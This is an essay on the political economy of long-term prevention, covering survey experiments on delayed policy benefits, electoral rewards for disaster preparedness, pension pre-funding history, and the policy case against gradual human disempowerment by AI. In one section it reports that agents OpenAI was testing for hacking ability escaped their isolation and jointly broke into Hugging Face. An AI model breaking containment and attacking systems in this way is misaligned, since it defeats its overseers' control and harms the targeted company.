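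People preferred earlier payoffs. Policies that paid off shortly after a participant's lifetime were 8 points less likely to be chosen than those that paid off within it, and policies that paid off long afterwards were 14 points less likely. But support did not drop sharply at the end of life, as it would have if people mainly wanted to see the benefits themselves. The table shows some of the steps that Barnfield compares. Because the steps differ in length, the last column gives the fall per year.

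| Age group | Increase in delay | Crosses the end of expected life? | Fall in chance of being chosen | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | 50 to 65 years | yes | 4 points | 0.27 |
| 20–34 | 65 to 100 years | no | 12 points | 0.34 |
| 35–54 | 30 to 50 years | yes | 7 points | 0.35 |
| 35–54 | 65 to 100 years | no | 10 points | 0.29 |
| 55 and over | 10 to 30 years | yes | 10 points | 0.50 |
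| 55 and over | 30 to 50 years | no | 9 points | 0.45 |

Within each age group, an extra year of delay reduces support by about as much when the benefits would arrive after respondents' likely deaths as when they would arrive around that time. The pattern was similar for people on the left and right, for people who think more or less about the future, and for parents and non-parents. Barnfield concludes that selfishness does not explain the discount, and he suggests that Jacobs and Matthews may be right to blame uncertainty. His experiment did not test uncertainty directly, so it supports that explanation only by ruling out an alternative.

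The participants also accepted delay in return for larger benefits. They much preferred saving 100,000 lives far in the future to saving 500 within their own lifetime. This shows that people will wait for a large enough benefit, but it is little evidence of how patient they are, because the later benefit was 200 times as large. At a discount rate of 5% a year, 100,000 lives saved a century from now count as much as 760 saved today, so even someone who discounts that steeply would choose the later policy. A later benefit only two or three times as large would be a better test of patience.

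### The disagreement over political trust

If uncertainty drives discounting, people who trust the government should mind delay less. Jacobs and Matthews found this in the United States, where timing mattered only to participants with little trust. In the Finnish experiment, the adverse effect of a long delay looked slightly smaller among people with high political trust, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

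The American result depends on whether people trust the government not to waste tax money. The draft measured trust with three standard questions, about whether people in government waste tax money, whether a few big interests run the government, and whether its leaders are crooked. Answers to the question about waste made a difference to how much people discounted, most clearly when participants had to say whether they would personally be willing to pay the reform's costs. Answers to the other two questions made no difference separately, and neither did all three combined.

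The largest difference appeared among 193 participants who had not read the reassurance. Of these, people who thought the government wastes "a lot" of tax money were 18 points less willing to pay, on a 100-point scale, when the payoff was 40 years away instead of 5. The rest showed no detectable discount. This contrast was significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard. The "high-trust" group was also not especially trusting, because only 19 people in the whole sample thought the government wastes little, and Jacobs and Matthews combined them with everyone who thought it wastes "some". The result seems to have held up in the second wave, since the later summary repeats it.

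The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The Finnish index measured trust in parliament, politicians and political parties, which is close to the general trust that made no difference in the American study either. It had no question about waste. The Finnish participants also read how likely each policy was to succeed, so they had less need to judge this from their opinion of politicians. Only 87 of them had high trust, and the discount was less than 4 points, which left little for trust to reduce.

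The type of policy may matter as well. The American reform asked people to pay into a fund for up to 40 years and rely on politicians to leave it alone, so a belief that governments waste money would matter there. This kind of distrust probably does make people discount more when a policy works like savings, but nobody has shown that greater trust would make the public more patient about policies in general.

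### Who holds the money

In a further set of experiments, Jacobs and Matthews (2017), in *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context*, varied the institution in charge rather than the timing of benefits. They start from the problem of time inconsistency, in which a government drops its plans once the money comes in. Citizens who expect this have a reason to refuse a tax even if they want the services it would fund.

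*Why citizens don't like paying for public goods* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2015) summarises three online experiments with representative samples of Americans. The first proposed raising the tax on petrol by a few cents a gallon to repair roads and bridges. Support was one-third higher if local governments or the Army Corps of Engineers, the branch of the US army that builds public works, would manage the repairs than if Congress would. Among conservatives, moving the repairs from Congress to local governments doubled support. Jacobs and Matthews traced the difference to people's confidence that each institution would keep its promises.

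The other two experiments tested budget rules. Putting the tax revenue in a trust fund, which the government can spend only on the stated purpose, raised support for investments in areas ranging from environmental protection to border control. Having unelected, non-partisan officials make the spending decisions did little to raise support, which is evidence against the idea that taking long-term policy away from politicians makes it popular. Participants seem to have wanted a rule about what the money was for, not just a change in who decided.

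These experiments do not show that trustworthy institutions make people more patient. An institution could change support for a policy by the same amount at every date, leaving the gap between early and late payoffs unchanged. This is roughly what happened in Finland, where participants were about 6 percentage points less likely to choose a policy if the EU would decide on it, with no clear sign that this effect depended on the delay. The distinction may not matter much to a government that wants to act early, because higher support at every date makes it safer to impose costs, even if people still like a policy less when its benefits arrive late.

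### Measuring patience and changing it

Researchers have also tried to measure individuals' patience and see whether patient people support long-term policies. Most simple measures run into the problem in the formula above, because a person who takes $100 today over $120 next year may be impatient or may doubt that the $120 will come. Bechtel, Jensen and colleagues (2023) write in *Measuring Time Preferences in Large Surveys* that standard methods mix up attitudes to risk with attitudes to time, and that some people give the answer they think sounds better. For mass surveys, they propose and experimentally test a cheaper version of a laboratory method called the convex time budget, in which people divide a sum of money between an earlier and a later payment.

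*Valuing the Future* (2024), a study of parenthood and climate policy, reviews research on patience and policy opinions and finds mixed results. Early surveys found almost no link between the two. Later ones found that patient people prefer larger investments in disaster preparedness, and that they support local projects with delayed benefits but not more complicated long-term policies. All these comparisons are hard to interpret because patient people differ from impatient ones in other ways that affect their politics, such as age and income.

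*Valuing the Future* avoids this problem by studying people whose view of the future changes. It uses a panel of 9,500 Americans who answered the same survey in 2010, 2012 and 2014. In that time 187 of them became parents, which earlier research links to caring more about the future. The study compared the change in each new parent's views with the change among similar people who did not have a child. Parenthood raised support for immediate climate action by 4.3 percentage points (plausible range 2.6 to 6.1), and the effect lasted at least two years.

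Two experiments then tried to lengthen people's time horizons. One asked a national sample to think about children and described global warming as a problem for future generations. The other asked parents to write about their children. Both lengthened time horizons and raised support for climate policy, and the longer horizons seemed to explain part of the added support.

The study defines a time horizon broadly, to include a sense of duty to future generations as well as patience. A new parent may just have gained someone to worry about, without becoming more patient. This would also explain why the parents Barnfield studied minded delay as much as everyone else. People can come to care more about a long-term problem and still prefer the solution that works sooner. This suggests governments could raise support for prevention without first making the public more patient.

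### From pensions and saved lives to AI

None of these experiments covered AI, so what they imply for gradual disempowerment depends on how closely preventing it resembles providing pensions, building roads or saving lives. The length of the delay is the easiest part to compare. Over the 10 to 20 years that worried researchers have in mind, the penalty for delay ranges from nothing in Finland to perhaps 5 to 10 points elsewhere. A token tax or a rule requiring human oversight would probably lose some support because its benefits come late, but it would lose more if it were expensive or if people thought the benefits were small.

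The benefits are harder to compare. Barnfield told people how many lives a policy would save, and Jacobs and Matthews could describe the pension reform in dollars a year, but there is no such unit for preserving human influence over the economy and the state. Participants in the pension experiment also had little reason to doubt that the problem existed, because Social Security's trustees had published projections of it. By contrast, many people would doubt that AI will displace them from public life.

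If uncertainty is the main cause of discounting, voters should discount the benefits of AI policy more than those of pensions. They would have to believe that the harm is coming, that the measure would reduce it and that later governments would keep the measure in place. Jacobs and Matthews suggest that simple policies are easier to believe in than complicated ones and that dedicated funds help. If so, a token tax paid into a fund that could be spent only on, say, retraining or public dividends should be more popular than the same tax paid into the general budget. This is a guess based on research on roads and border control, though, and a dedicated fund would not persuade people who doubt the harm itself.

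The experiments also leave out what may be the main difficulty with a slow-onset risk. They made sure participants noticed the later benefit, whereas people would have few occasions to notice a gradual loss of influence. Every experiment gave the benefit a date or a span of years, and none compared a sudden harm with an equal harm that builds up a little each year, so they cannot show whether people mind gradual harms less.

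An experiment could test this by describing the same eventual loss of influence as either sudden or gradual, varying its date separately, and stating the probability in every version. It would also have to check whether participants believed the probability, because expert assurances in the pension study hardly changed what people believed about a reform of a familiar programme. People are likely to hold at least as firmly to their own views on whether machines will take over the work of government.

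## Whether elections punish spending on prevention

In real elections, voters judge a government mostly by what happened while it was in office. They notice the tax that pays for a flood barrier but cannot see the damage it prevents. If voters behave this way, a government that spends on prevention is blamed for the tax and gets no credit for the protection.

### Looking competent at the future's expense

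In 1975 the economist William Nordhaus argued that governments exploit voters' tendency to judge them on their record. In Ogami's summary, they stimulate the economy before an election to cut unemployment, then impose austerity afterwards to bring down inflation. Nordhaus concluded that a democracy with such voters "will make decisions biased against future generations". Jacobs objects that this theory implies no government would ever accept costs now for later gains, so it cannot explain why governments differ.

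Nordhaus's argument relies on voters who never learn. Bonfiglioli and Gancia (2013), in *Uncertainty, Electoral Incentives and Political Myopia*, derive a similar bias for voters who understand exactly what politicians are doing. Their model has two terms of office with an election in between:

1. A politician of unknown ability takes office and decides how hard to work and how much to invest in policies that pay off next term.
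2. Investment makes this term's results worse. Voters see the results, which also depend on ability, effort and luck, but they cannot see the investment or the effort.
3. Voters re-elect the politician if the results are at least as good as they would expect from someone of average ability.
4. The politician can improve the odds by investing a little less, because voters would mistake the better results for talent.
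5. Voters foresee this and expect better results. A politician who invested the right amount would then fall short and look incompetent.

Politicians gain nothing from this. The chance of re-election is one half, just as it would be if everyone invested properly, but a politician who broke the pattern alone would be more likely to lose. The amount they invest, *i*, satisfies

$$\delta f'(i) = 1 + \delta g R, \qquad g = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi(\sigma_\theta^2+\sigma_s^2)}}$$

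where δ is the weight on next term, *f′(i)* is next term's return on the last unit invested, and *R* is the value of staying in office. The two variances measure how widely ability and luck vary, and *g* is the fall in the chance of re-election when results get worse by one unit. Someone who cared only about society's welfare would stop investing where δ*f′(i)* equals 1. The extra term is the politician's private cost of looking worse.

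The model has a surprising implication about uncertainty. When ability and luck vary a lot, a small cut in investment barely changes the chance of re-election, so politicians are less tempted to make it. In an invented example with *f(i)* = 2√*i*, δ = 1 and *R* = 2, the best investment for society is 1:

| Combined spread of ability and luck (standard deviation) | Investment the politician chooses | Return on the investment minus its cost |
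|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| No concern for re-election | 1.00 | 1.00 |

But uncertainty also makes politicians work less hard, because effort does less for their chances of reelection, and it makes weak politicians harder for voters to remove. Bonfiglioli and Gancia therefore cannot say in general whether uncertainty makes society better off. Similarly, a one-term limit would remove the temptation to underinvest, but also the reward for effort and the chance to keep a good politician.

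They support the model with data on 20 rich countries from 1975 to 2000. When the gap between actual and potential output had varied by one percentage point more over the previous five years, the government's deficit was later about 0.35% of GDP lower. They controlled for growth and fiscal crises, but this is still a correlation, and deficits are only one form of short-termism. The uncertainty in the model is about how much credit politicians deserve for results, whereas doubt about whether a policy will work probably makes governments less willing to pay for it.

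The electoral penalty for investing also depends on what voters know. If most voters are uninformed about the government's choices only with probability *m*, the penalty shrinks to *m* times its former size, because voters who can see the investment no longer confuse it with incompetence. This raises the practical question of whether voters know about prevention at all.

### Relief and preparedness in American counties

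Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested how voters respond to prevention using US county data from the presidential elections of 1988 to 2004. They divided federal disaster spending into relief, which pays for the consequences of a disaster, and preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake contingency planning. They then matched spending in the three years before each election with disaster damage and the vote for the president's party. By comparing each county with itself over time and removing national swings, they could separate the effect of spending from lasting differences between counties.

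| | Relief | Preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| Average federal spending a year, 1985–2004 | $3.05 billion | $195 million |
| Effect on the vote for the president's party | up 0.77 points when spending rises from $1 to $10 a person | none detectable |
| Effect on later disaster damage | none detectable | about $7 less damage per dollar in one four-year election cycle |

By their estimate, $27,000 of relief won the president's party one extra vote. Politicians seem to have responded to this incentive, since counties that had voted more heavily for the president's party received more relief, but not more preparedness money.

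Healy and Malhotra found that a 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47.0 billion a cycle and preparedness spending averaged $670 million over two cycles, so an extra $6.7 million prevented $49.4 million of damage, or $7.37 per dollar. When they included benefits in later cycles, assuming a 4% interest rate and projects that lose 6% of their effectiveness a year, they estimated a return of about $15 per dollar.

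That figure is less certain than it looks. The standard error of their estimate implies a return of roughly $1.60 to $13 in one cycle, or about $3 to $27 in total. The estimate is also an average over past projects, and they acknowledge that the next project would probably return less. Even the lower figures would make preparedness worthwhile, though.

Healy and Malhotra considered several explanations for why voters ignored preparedness spending. One is that the benefits arrive too late for the president who paid for them to claim credit. But voters also did not reward projects that started and finished within a single term, which made up about 45% of preparedness spending. Another is that voters notice only big projects, but they found no sign of a reward above any size.

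The best-supported explanation is that voters reward money they receive personally. Direct payments, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops, accounted for the whole effect of relief on votes. Relief that helped a whole community, such as grants to local governments for clearing debris, won no detectable votes, although its benefits were immediate. Most preparedness spending is also collective, so voters' failure to reward it may have little to do with when the benefits arrive.

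Healy and Malhotra also concluded that shortsightedness probably does not explain the result, because they found similar effects when they counted only spending in the year before an election. This test is weak, since a shortsighted voter would ignore even a recently funded flood barrier, whose benefits would still lie in the future. Voters in their data do not reward preparedness, but the reason remains partly unclear.

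### Voters who favour prevention when asked

Many political scientists took Healy and Malhotra's findings as evidence that the public does not want prevention. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue that this is a mistake, because Healy and Malhotra measured votes, not opinions. Voters might want prevention but not know when a government has paid for it.

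Researchers surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the 2021 survey, 69% of participants wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also put prevention first. Participants kept this preference after reading arguments for relief. Before the survey introduced the idea of prevention, 30% mentioned it in their own words, about as many as mentioned relief.

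In the part most relevant to elections, participants imagined a governor seeking re-election. In some versions, the governor had raised taxes and cut other programmes to increase spending on prevention or relief. In others, the governor had avoided those costs by not increasing spending. The benefit to the governor was 3.3 times as large for prevention as for relief. Prevention spending raised the share of people who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for relief.

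Participants in the governor experiment were told what the governor had done, which real voters may not know. The experiment therefore shows how people would vote if prevention were as visible as relief. The samples were not drawn at random from the population, and people who approve of a tax in a survey may resent it when they have to pay it.

Gilens and colleagues checked the last point against real votes. They found 11 general-election referendums since 1990 in which state legislatures asked voters to approve measures devoted to disaster preparedness. Voters approved 82% of them, against 75% of comparable referendums on all subjects. Some took place soon after a disaster, and legislatures presumably avoid proposing measures they expect to lose. Still, these voters were willing to pay for preparedness when the ballot paper stated what the money was for.

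The two studies are compatible if voters support prevention but rarely hear about it. That would also fit Bonfiglioli and Gancia's model, in which governments lose votes for investment only when voters can't see it. Whether voters don't want prevention or don't know about it, a government that cares only about re-election has little reason to pay for it. The remedy depends on which is true, because governments need protection from voters in the first case and need to inform them in the second.

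### What politicians believe

Governments may not try to tell voters about spending on prevention, because politicians tend to think voters are not interested. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a brief on research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), reports that legislators typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster than about preparing for one. According to Gilens and colleagues' description of the same research, ordinary people thought their state should spend about six times as much as it did on both relief and preparedness.

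This low opinion of voters is common among politicians. King's College London's *Politicians hold pessimistic view of voters capabilities* describes interviews with almost 1,000 politicians in 11 democracies and a survey of 12,000 citizens. The politicians tended to believe that voters care more about the short term than the long term, while citizens were less likely to describe voters this way. Citizens may overrate themselves, and the county data are closer to the politicians' view. But a politician who expects voters to punish spending on prevention will avoid it even if that expectation is wrong, and so will never discover the mistake.

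Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2023), in *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters*, surveyed more than 1,500 elected politicians over several years and gave them a decision that involved a trade-off between the short and the long term. Politicians who thought their constituents cared about the long term were more likely to take a long-term view themselves. This could be because politicians act on what they believe voters want, or because far-sighted politicians assume that everyone else is far-sighted too. A survey that records both the belief and the choice cannot easily distinguish between these explanations.

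If fear of voters were the main problem, politicians should be most short-sighted just before an election. Ogami's review finds mixed evidence for this. Democracies pass fewer climate laws in election years, and across 125 countries ruling parties produce fewer environmental laws in the year before a legislative election. But Sheffer and colleagues found no evidence that an approaching election made Canadian local politicians reluctant to invest in infrastructure. In the US House of Representatives, members of both parties were more likely to vote for environmental policies before an election, including those who received a lot of money from oil and gas companies. Elections can evidently push politicians towards a long-term policy when voters already support it and are paying attention.

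### Electoral safety and its limits

Jacobs' condition of electoral safety applies to policies that voters would otherwise punish. He lists weak competition, crises, voters' inattention and the design of existing programmes as sources of this safety. An existing programme's design can help to hide a cost, for instance by spreading it over many small payments.

There is fairly good evidence that weaker electoral competition helps long-term policy. Ogami reports that rich democracies with less electoral competition have higher petrol taxes and invest more in climate policy. Swedish local politicians who feel electorally safer are less likely to see a conflict between investing for the long term and winning elections. But Republicans in the US House who had won narrowly were more likely to support environmental measures around election time, to attract voters.

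The British pension reform of 1986 illustrates why Jacobs thinks electoral safety is not enough. Margaret Thatcher had a large majority and a divided opposition, but her government mostly postponed the costs. American presidents who were much less secure accepted large tax increases in 1977 and 1983. Thatcher could have imposed similar costs and chose not to, so a safe government also needs a reason to invest.

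It is harder to show that electoral safety is necessary. The referendums in which voters approved preparedness spending suggest that governments don't always need it, since some policies that cost money now are popular. Jacobs could reply that popularity counts as safety, but his condition would then mean little more than that governments avoid policies that lose them elections. The condition is more informative if it applies only to costs that voters would resent.

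Governments that act on AI risk can probably avoid punishment at elections most easily when voters barely notice the costs. Companies would pay a token tax first, and most people would encounter it only as slightly higher prices for services that use AI. A rule that kept human officials in charge of benefit decisions would cost the public mainly in forgone savings, which are as hard to see as a prevented disaster. The companies that sell AI would notice both measures immediately, and could pay for campaigns to make voters notice them too.

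Hiding a policy does not hide its effect on the economy, though. In Bonfiglioli and Gancia's model, voters never see the investment, but they punish the politician for the worse results. In their data, the gap between output and its potential typically had a standard deviation of 1.85%. If that figure stood for the whole spread of ability and luck, a measure that reduced output by 0.1% would lower the chance of re-election by about 2 percentage points, and a measure that reduced output by 1% would lower it by about 20 points. This is only a rough illustration, but it suggests that a government could quietly adopt a cheap measure against gradual disempowerment and would have to defend an expensive one openly.

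### The Hugging Face break-in as a focusing event

A dramatic event could make an expensive measure easier to defend. One occurred in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had joined the attack.

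The break-in got the attention of companies and politicians. Axios reported in August and September that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks and that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation into the breach. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules. Later that month, President Trump and the heads of leading technology firms signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press.

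It is hard to say how much of this the break-in caused. Axios also reported that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition regulator, had begun an industry-wide investigation before OpenAI disclosed its role, so the break-in cannot have prompted that investigation. Other incidents and warnings from AI executives came in the same weeks. The Senate investigation is the clearest effect, because it concerns the breach itself.

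All these responses address AI systems that escape control or cause sudden damage. Outside auditors might catch a model that breaks out of a test, but they would not stop a government from coming to depend on a few AI companies for revenue, or officials from handing their decisions to software. A focusing event draws attention to one kind of harm, and people ask for measures that would have prevented that event.

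Officials at the federal disaster agency told Healy and Malhotra that the emphasis on relief had grown partly because critics of the response to a 1989 earthquake and a 1992 hurricane had concentrated on failures to help victims afterwards. These disasters made the risk more visible but moved policy away from preparing for it.

The second example is closer to the case of gradual AI risk. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, federal spending on preparing for natural disasters fell from $1.59 a person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 in the three years before the 2004 election. Total preparedness spending, including grants to fire departments that were mostly related to terrorism, rose to $3.55. Healy and Malhotra think a shift in priorities towards terrorism explains the fall, so a sudden threat seems to have drawn money away from a less dramatic one.

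The July 2026 break-in might have drawn government attention away from gradual disempowerment, but nobody has shown that it did. Governments were paying little attention to the problem before then, so the break-in had little to displace. It could even have helped, because officials who learn that companies cannot control their agents may hesitate to give those agents more responsibility. Researchers could check by counting how often legislators mentioned wages, public revenue and human control of official decisions in hearings on AI before and after July. If these subjects came up less often while the number of hearings grew, the break-in would have crowded them out.

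A slow-onset risk might also produce focusing events, such as a large employer replacing most of its staff within a few months. That would draw public attention to jobs and compensation. But the loss of political influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear could continue even if every displaced worker received a generous payment.

### AI in the November 2026 elections

On 3 November 2026 Americans will elect the whole House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate and most state governors. Politicians have already taken positions on whether to restrain AI. The Associated Press reported in September that Trump had vowed never to "stifle" it while leading executives urged caution. Trump and Hawley disagree although both are Republicans, so the dispute does not simply follow party lines. Candidates of either party may therefore be able to support prevention, as with disaster policy, where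 most Republicans also favoured it.

Opinion polls are a poor guide to whether governments would gain votes by spending on prevention. Nearly seven in ten Americans told Gilens and colleagues that prevention should come first, but county results from earlier elections show no reward for it. A similar majority could favor AI regulation and still never consider AI when choosing a candidate. Pollsters would learn more by asking people which issues will decide their vote before mentioning AI. They would also need to ask which harm people have in mind, because someone worried about hacking and someone worried about losing political influence might both name "AI" but want quite different laws.

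The election results will be hard to interpret for the same reason. If a candidate wins after promising to stop dangerous AI agents, that will show that voters reward action against a sudden harm they have heard about. To find out whether voters punish prevention of a gradual harm, researchers would need candidates who had already imposed a cost to prevent one, such as a governor who had raised taxes to keep human staff in public offices. They could then compare the governor's support among voters who knew the reason for the tax and voters who knew only that their taxes had gone up.

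## Uncertainty about whether acting now will pay off

Ministers and officials, like voters, doubt that a distant benefit will arrive, and they may refuse a policy for that reason even when no election threatens them. Jacobs' second condition is that leaders expect the benefit to arrive. Jacobs calls the obstacle to meeting this condition a problem of prediction, and Boston adds that even the most far-sighted leaders cannot bind their successors.

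### Refusal without impatience

Doubt alone is enough to make a patient government refuse. Take the policy that costs 10 now and returns 25 in ten years, and a government with a yearly discount factor of 0.97 and no present bias. If the benefit is certain, it is worth 18.4 today, and the government accepts. Now suppose there is a 7% chance each year that a later government undoes the policy, so that the benefit is lost. The expected value falls to

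$$25 \times 0.97^{10} \times 0.93^{10} \approx 8.9$$

which is less than the cost, and the government refuses. A 7% risk sounds small, but over ten years it leaves the policy only a 48% chance of surviving. In a country that votes every four years, it amounts to a one-in-four chance that each new parliament will repeal the policy. The government would accept only if the yearly risk were below about 6%.

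As with voters' doubts, this refusal is easy to mistake for impatience, because the doubtful government behaves almost exactly like a steadily impatient one with a discount factor of 0.90. But the two would respond differently to a legal safeguard that cut the yearly risk of repeal to 2%. The doubtful government would then value the benefit at 15.1 and accept, while the impatient one would still refuse because it was never worried about repeal.

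A long causal chain can reduce a policy's expected benefit as much as the risk of repeal does. If the benefit depends on three independent steps, each with an 80% chance of success, all three succeed only about half the time, and the expected benefit is 9.4. Adding the risk of repeal lowers it to 4.6.

The risk of repeal may also fall over time. If it were 7% a year for three years and 1% afterwards, the benefit in the example would be worth 13.8 and the government would accept. Changing a rule becomes expensive once firms and agencies have organised themselves around it. *Why do we need social singularity?* gives the example of Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, in which Parliament settled a fight between railway companies over the width of their tracks. A pool of money is much easier to undo than a railway gauge, as the history of pensions shows.

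### A fund that Britain refused and a fund that Germany lost

Under pay-as-you-go financing, a government pays this year's pensions from this year's contributions, while under pre-funding it builds up contributions in a fund to pay pensions later. Pre-funding is a policy investment, and it is usually less popular because it costs more at first and pays smaller pensions in the near term.

In 1925, Conservative ministers in Britain designed a fully pre-funded pension scheme. According to Jacobs (2013), in *Process-tracing the Effects of Ideas*, they sent the plan to a committee of civil servants, who rejected it because they did not trust elected politicians to resist pressure to spend the fund. Jacobs found no evidence that anyone in government considered pre-funding again.

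Pressure from voters probably doesn't explain why the fund was dropped, because the ministers, who had to face voters, proposed this unpopular option and career officials removed it. Jacobs considers whether the officials were only anticipating what ministers would decide, but thinks this unlikely because the ministers had proposed the fund themselves.

Germany had made the opposite choice in 1889, when it created the world's first public pension scheme. Its officials thought of pensions as a kind of insurance, and transcripts of their private meetings show them reasoning like commercial insurers. Jacobs found no mention of the risk that a future government might raid the fund, although its opponents would have had good reason to bring this up. Within 30 years, politicians had diverted the money to other uses and the fund was gone.

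Jacobs' condition therefore depends on what leaders believe about the risk, which may differ from the real risk. The German officials invested because the danger of misuse did not occur to them, whereas concern about that danger led the British officials to refuse. Germany's experience suggests that the British officials had reason to worry. A refusal to invest can reflect good judgement about politicians, even if it looks short-sighted to people who wanted the fund.

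### The German reforms of 1989 and 2001

A century after its first pension scheme, Germany had to decide again how much of its pensions to fund in advance. By then they were entirely pay-as-you-go, and accounts differ on why. Jacobs stresses political misuse of the original fund, while Rürup, in *The German Pension System*, blames the Second World War, which destroyed most of the country's capital and left no other way to provide the elderly with an income. In 1957 the German parliament decided to convert the scheme gradually to pay-as-you-go, and about ten years later the scheme had spent its remaining capital. In February 2003 its reserve would have covered less than 14 days of spending.

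Germany was under strong pressure to reform its pensions. According to Jacobs' chapter *Reforming German Pensions, 1989 and 2001* (2012), headed "Constrained by uncertainty" in his book, experts expected an ageing population to hit Germany earlier and harder than most industrialised countries. By the end of the twentieth century, contributions for pensions, health care and unemployment insurance added 40% to employers' wage bills.

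The 1989 reform shows how quickly a forecast can go out of date. *German Pension Policies* notes that parliament passed it on 9 November 1989, the day the Berlin Wall came down. Over the next ten years, a scheme that lawmakers had reformed for West Germany had to serve a united country with high unemployment and early retirement in the former East, which no pension expert could reasonably have allowed for.

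Slower changes had already made the assumptions of 1889 outdated. In the early years of the scheme, men retired at 70 and male life expectancy at birth was below 45. By the early 2000s, male life expectancy was above 75 and the average retirement age was below 60.

The 2001 reform did ask people to pay early for a later benefit, but mainly outside the state scheme. Schmahl (2003) describes it as a partial shift from compulsory pay-as-you-go pensions to voluntary private ones backed by savings. The reform also changed how the state scheme was balanced. Governments had previously set contributions to cover promised pensions, but now they would set pensions according to the contributions they could collect, which would lower benefits.

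According to IMK (2012), a research institute with links to Germany's trade unions, lawmakers hoped that the private accounts, known as Riester pensions after the minister in charge, would bring higher returns than pay-as-you-go alone. But the law also required providers to guarantee that savers would get back at least what they had paid in, not adjusted for inflation.

Private accounts partly reduce the worry that led British officials to reject a fund, because a finance minister cannot easily spend the money in them. But people can choose not to save, and the returns depend on financial markets. The 2001 reform fits Jacobs' idea that leaders invest cautiously when they are unsure of the result, but IMK also lists lower labour costs and greater competitiveness among the reform's aims. Employers could expect those benefits fairly soon, so the reform is weaker evidence about how governments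 treat purely distant benefits.

### What people can measure about human influence

A minister considering a measure against gradual disempowerment has much less evidence than the German ministers, who could argue about birth rates, payrolls and contributions. The table lists the main steps of the argument, with a possible indicator for each, the evidence so far, and how the indicator could mislead.

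| Step in the argument | Possible indicator | Evidence so far | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over paid work | Labour's share of national income | About 60% in the US for over a century | The share could fall for other reasons, such as monopoly profits |
| Governments lose revenue from wages | Labour taxes as a share of GDP | Rose in most OECD countries in 2024 | Higher tax rates can hide a shrinking tax base |
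| People hand decisions to AI | Share of corporate and official decisions that AI makes | A rough judgement that the share is small | People may sign off decisions that they did not really make |
| People come to depend on AI | How well people and offices manage without it | Early studies of emotional attachment | Heavy use is not the same as dependence |
| Citizens lose influence over the state | No agreed measure | History and an analogy with oil states | Elections could continue as normal |

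The first step is the easiest to check. Kulveit and colleagues note that in 1961 the economist Nicholas Kaldor listed the steady labour share among his basic facts about economic growth. After such long stability, a large and lasting fall would stand out. It is therefore possible to test both Long's forecast that AI will not reduce the share and the more common forecast that it will. A fall of two or three points over a few years, however, would not show which is right.

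The labour share measures who receives income, not who makes decisions. A company could keep all its staff while letting software choose whom to hire, where to invest and which suppliers to use. Its wage bill would stay the same while its employees lost most of their influence over what it did. Kulveit and colleagues judge that people have so far delegated only "some small amount of choices", for example in product recommendations, trading and logistics. They give no count, so nobody could use their judgement to tell whether the amount had doubled a year later.

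Studies of dependence are at an early stage. *Why do we need social singularity?* describes a controlled experiment by Nozawa and colleagues (2026), who placed robots designed for touch and warmth in homes with children. The robots could not speak, but the children formed strong bonds with them within days and turned to them for security when their mothers were away. The experiment is evidence that people can become attached to machines quickly, but it provides little evidence on whether adults who rely on AI at work lose control over their institutions. There is also no conclusive evidence yet on whether such attachments replace human ones in the long term.

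A better test of dependence would be to switch the AI off. Each year, a tax office could ask staff to process a sample of cases without it and record their time and errors. If the results got steadily worse, the office would be losing its ability to take decisions back from the AI, the part of the hypothesis that matters most for whether the loss of human influence is permanent.

Reliable indicators could also help politicians who disagree about the future to agree on a policy. For example, a law could impose a token tax only if labour's share of income stayed below 55% for three years. A politician who expected no such fall could vote for the law, believing the tax would never take effect. But the labour share might fall too late, after firms and governments had reorganised around AI. A present-biased government could also break its promise and repeal the law just before the tax was due.

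The danger may be large enough to make this precision unnecessary. If the benefit in the earlier example were 250 instead of 25, the policy would be worthwhile even with only a 6% chance of working. This argument is reasonable for anyone who accepts that a catastrophe is possible, but it does not help much with Jacobs' condition, because leaders who disagree about whether the danger exists will also disagree about how large the benefit is.

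### Whether people would resist

People might notice that they were losing influence and stop it. The philosopher Petr Jedlička developed this objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026). He argues that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes the problem worse. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, for instance, companies that profit from AI gain more money to influence politics, which leads to still more AI. Jedlička thinks the scenarios leave out feedback that would slow this process, such as public anger that grows as AI spreads and leads to organised opposition.

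His precedents include the Luddites, English textile workers who destroyed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the early 1830s, in which protesters broke threshing machines. He sees early signs of something similar in hunger strikes against AI, attempts to sabotage models by corrupting their training data, and the American screenwriters' demands in 2023 for rules on the use of AI. Workers displaced by AI may also organise better than the Luddites did, because many are highly skilled professionals.

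Jedlička admits that the direct effect of the Luddites and the Swing rioters was often short-lived. Modern strikes can achieve more, but they work because employers need the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that need, so unions would lose their bargaining power. They also expect companies to use their growing wealth to shape public opinion and states to gain new ways of influencing culture, which would make it harder for people to organise. Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues barely explore open conflict and assume AI would help the security forces contain a revolt.

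The two positions may apply at different times. Resistance should work best while employers, tax offices and armies still depend on people. Jedlička's objection is therefore strong against the idea that people will stay passive over the next ten years, but weaker against the claim that they could not recover their influence once they lost it.

He instead expects conflict between people who live off the AI industry and people whom it has displaced. He also thinks a "social singularity" is possible, in which people abruptly change society because they expect very powerful AI, perhaps before it exists. This could halt the technology, or it could strengthen the people in power if they suppressed the unrest.

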